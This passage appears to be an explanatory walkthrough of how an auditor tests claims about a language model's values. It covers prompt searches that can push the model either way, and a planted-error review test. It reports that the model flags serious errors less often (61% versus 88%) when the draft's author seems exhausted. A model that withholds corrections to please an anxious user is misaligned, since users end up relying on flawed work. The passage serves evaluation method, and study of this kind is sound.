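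Next, the auditor runs two prompt searches of equal size on half of the pairs and tests the best prompt from each on the rest. One prompt makes the model favor candor 99 percent of the time, and the other makes it favor sparing feelings 97 percent of the time, so the first claim is true of both positions. The auditor also reads the prompts. The second describes a reader whose husband has just died, so it may have changed the question rather than the model's general view.

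For the third claim, the auditor collects 200 draft reports and plants a serious error in each. The model reviews each draft twice, once with a neutral note from the author and once with a note saying that the author is exhausted and hopes the draft is finished. The auditor uses several versions of each note, with no optimized prompt or mention of candor. The model points out the error in 88 percent of drafts with a neutral note and 61 percent of drafts with a note from an exhausted author.

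With the neutral notes, the model found most of the errors, so inability doesn't explain the 27-point drop. The auditor may then write, "Across 40 plain wordings in four settings, this version of the model favored candor in 74 percent of replies, though optimized prompts could produce either position. When reviewing drafts, it pointed out serious errors less often if the author seemed anxious." Shortening this to "the model values candor" would leave out the result that matters most to an anxious author. If the first optimized prompt were the only evidence, the auditor could write only, "We found a prompt that makes this model favor candor."
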